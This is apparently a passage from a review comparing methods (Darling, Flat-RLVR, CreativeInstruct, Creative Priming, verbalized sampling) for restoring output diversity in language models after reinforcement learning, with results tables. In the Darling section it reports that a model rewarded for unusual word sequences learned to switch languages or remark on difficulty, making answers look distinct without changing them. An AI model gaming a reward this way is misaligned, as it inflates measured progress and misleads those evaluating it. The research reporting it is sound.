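Darling improved quality and diversity over both GRPO and the starting model. It also beat GRPO on both measures when Li and colleagues tested the models on the same *NoveltyBench* prompts at a range of temperatures. Whether the 8B or 70B model gained more diversity depends on the baseline. Darling gave 3.4 more distinct answers than GRPO at 8B and 2.0 more at 70B. Its gain over the starting model was 0.2 at 8B and 1.3 at 70B.

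There are two reasons to discount these results somewhat. The classifier that supplied the diversity reward was trained on the same human labels as *NoveltyBench*'s classifier, so the reward closely resembled the test metric. Darling also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. That change alone raised GRPO's quality from 48.7% to 52.6% at 8B, more than half of Darling's advantage. With the division left in, Darling produced only 3.35 distinct answers.

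The choice of diversity score mattered just as much. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in no other answer, the 8B model's writing was about as good but it gave only 3.59 distinct answers. In mathematics the substitute lost nearly all of Darling's advantage over GRPO:

| Qwen3-4B-Base, average of four competitions | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
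| Start | 14.3% | 50.2% |
| GRPO | 23.4% | 53.4% |
| With unusual word sequences as the diversity score | 22.5% | 54.5% |
| Darling | 26.9% | 61.0% |

The model had learned to switch languages or comment on the problem's difficulty, which made the wording unusual without changing the solution. With the classifier, Darling beat GRPO at both 4B and 14B. Its lead in pass@1 was 3.5 points at 4B and 1.9 at 14B, while its lead in pass@128 was 7.6 points at 4B and 10.2 at 14B.

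### Newer training methods

Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, change the optimiser but not the reward. At regular intervals, their method finds the small change to the model's parameters that would hurt the training objective most, then computes the update from that worse position. This favours parameter values where nearby values also perform well. They argue that the method limits updates that would widen the gap between common and rare correct answers, and they measured a smaller gap in a 1.5B model during training.

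On mathematics, adding this step to GRPO and two of its variants raised average pass@256 by 2.5 to 3.4 points in the 1.5B model and by 1.2 to 2.0 points in a 1B model. Pass@1 stayed level or fell by up to 0.4 points. At 3B, pass@256 rose from 59.4% to 61.4%, just above the starting model's 60.8%, and pass@1 fell from 18.5% to 18.2%. Many of the uncertainty ranges overlap. On programming problems, a different 1.5B model built for code gained 4.0 points of pass@256 over GRPO but lost 2.2 points of pass@1, and its coverage remained below the starting model's. The step seems to increase diversity with little loss of precision on mathematics, but with the usual loss on code.

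*CREATIVEINSTRUCT* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) presents a method that aims to recover the variety of base models in stories. The method generates training text by switching token by token between a base model and its post-trained version, and puts special markers around the base model's passages. The post-trained model then learns from this text to insert the markers itself, so only one model has to run.

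In five models from 7B to 32B, the plots became more varied when measured by a language model that compared the structure of their events. Other measures gave conflicting results. In Qwen3-8B, the average embedding distance fell from 0.399 to 0.369 with one embedding model and rose from 0.344 to 0.351 with another. Changes in quality were also mixed. A model trained to predict expert preferences gave higher scores to plots from four of the five models, but ratings of relevance to the prompt fell for all five.

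The largest exception was Qwen3-32B, where predicted writing quality dropped from 7.39 to 6.32 and plot diversity hardly changed. This may have little to do with the model's size, because its developer never released the base version, so Sahu and colleagues trained it on text from the older Qwen2.5 models.

*Creative Priming* trains a separate model to write short guidance for each prompt and leaves the answering model unchanged. Training rewards guidance that leads to good answers that differ from each other and from the model's usual ones. With Qwen3-8B, 64 attempts at a *NoveltyBench* prompt produced an average of 22.8 answers that were good, new to the model and distinct. Two methods that trained the answering model directly, one of them Darling, produced 16.4 and 7.6. With the same guidance, four commercial models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, and answer quality rose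 by 0.5% to 4.6%.

That transfer is impressive because nobody retrained the commercial models. It suggests that a better prompt can still recover at least some of the missing variety. The test behind the count of 22.8 slightly favours the method, because it requires unusual answers, and guidance that was rewarded for producing them should do well on it.

### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized sampling needs no training. The user asks for several jokes, say five, with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the method together with their account of typicality bias, reason that a narrowed model has one most likely reply to each kind of request. When the request is for a single joke, that reply is a particular joke, but when the request is for a distribution of jokes, it is a list, which can reflect much more of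 what the model learned in pre-training.

The model writes the stated probabilities as text, and they need not match its actual probabilities. The method can also produce limited variety across repeated requests. If the model lists the same five jokes every time, a hundred requests will still yield only five different jokes.

In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request. They also reported that larger models benefit more, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gaining 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence about scale, because the developers do not publish these models' parameter counts and the models in each pair differ in training as well as size.

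Chen and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with PowerFlow and found that verbalized sampling lowered the quality of writing in models of 7B parameters and below. The two findings are consistent if verbalized sampling depends on a model's ability to follow a complicated instruction. A small model may write worse poems when it has to produce several in one reply, keep them different and give each a sensible probability than when it writes only one. But the two teams used different models and judges, so their results don't show at what size the method starts to help, or whether size explains the difference.

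### Which remedies raised both measures?

| Remedy | Sizes | Beat GRPO on both? | Beat the starting model on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential smoothing | 1.5B–8B | Yes, by pass@64 | Yes, in one comparison |
| UCPO | 1.5B and 7B | In one of three models | Not reported |
| α-DPG | 7B | Narrowly, at α = 0.999 | At α = 0.25 by pass@256, but not by entropy |
| Darling, mathematics | 4B and 14B | Yes | Yes at 4B |
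| Darling, open-ended requests | 8B and 70B | Yes | Yes |
| Flat-RLVR | 1B–3B | No, pass@1 is level or slightly lower in most cases | Yes at 3B on mathematics, no on code |
| CreativeInstruct | 7B–32B | Not compared | Depends on the measures of quality and diversity |

Darling has the broadest support because it improved both precision and diversity on two kinds of task and over a wide range of model sizes. It is also the clearest case of a gain that depends on the diversity score used. In mathematics, Darling with a score based on wording was slightly below GRPO on pass@1 and only slightly above it on pass@128. For α-DPG, whether the model kept its diversity depends on whether diversity is measured by coverage or by entropy.

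Model size made a visible difference in only a few cases. UCPO reduced precision at 1.5B but barely reduced it at 7B, and verbalized sampling seems to work better with more capable models. Neither pattern comes from a test of several sizes under matched conditions. Mode replay is the only remedy with a direct measurement of correct-mode diversity at more than one size.
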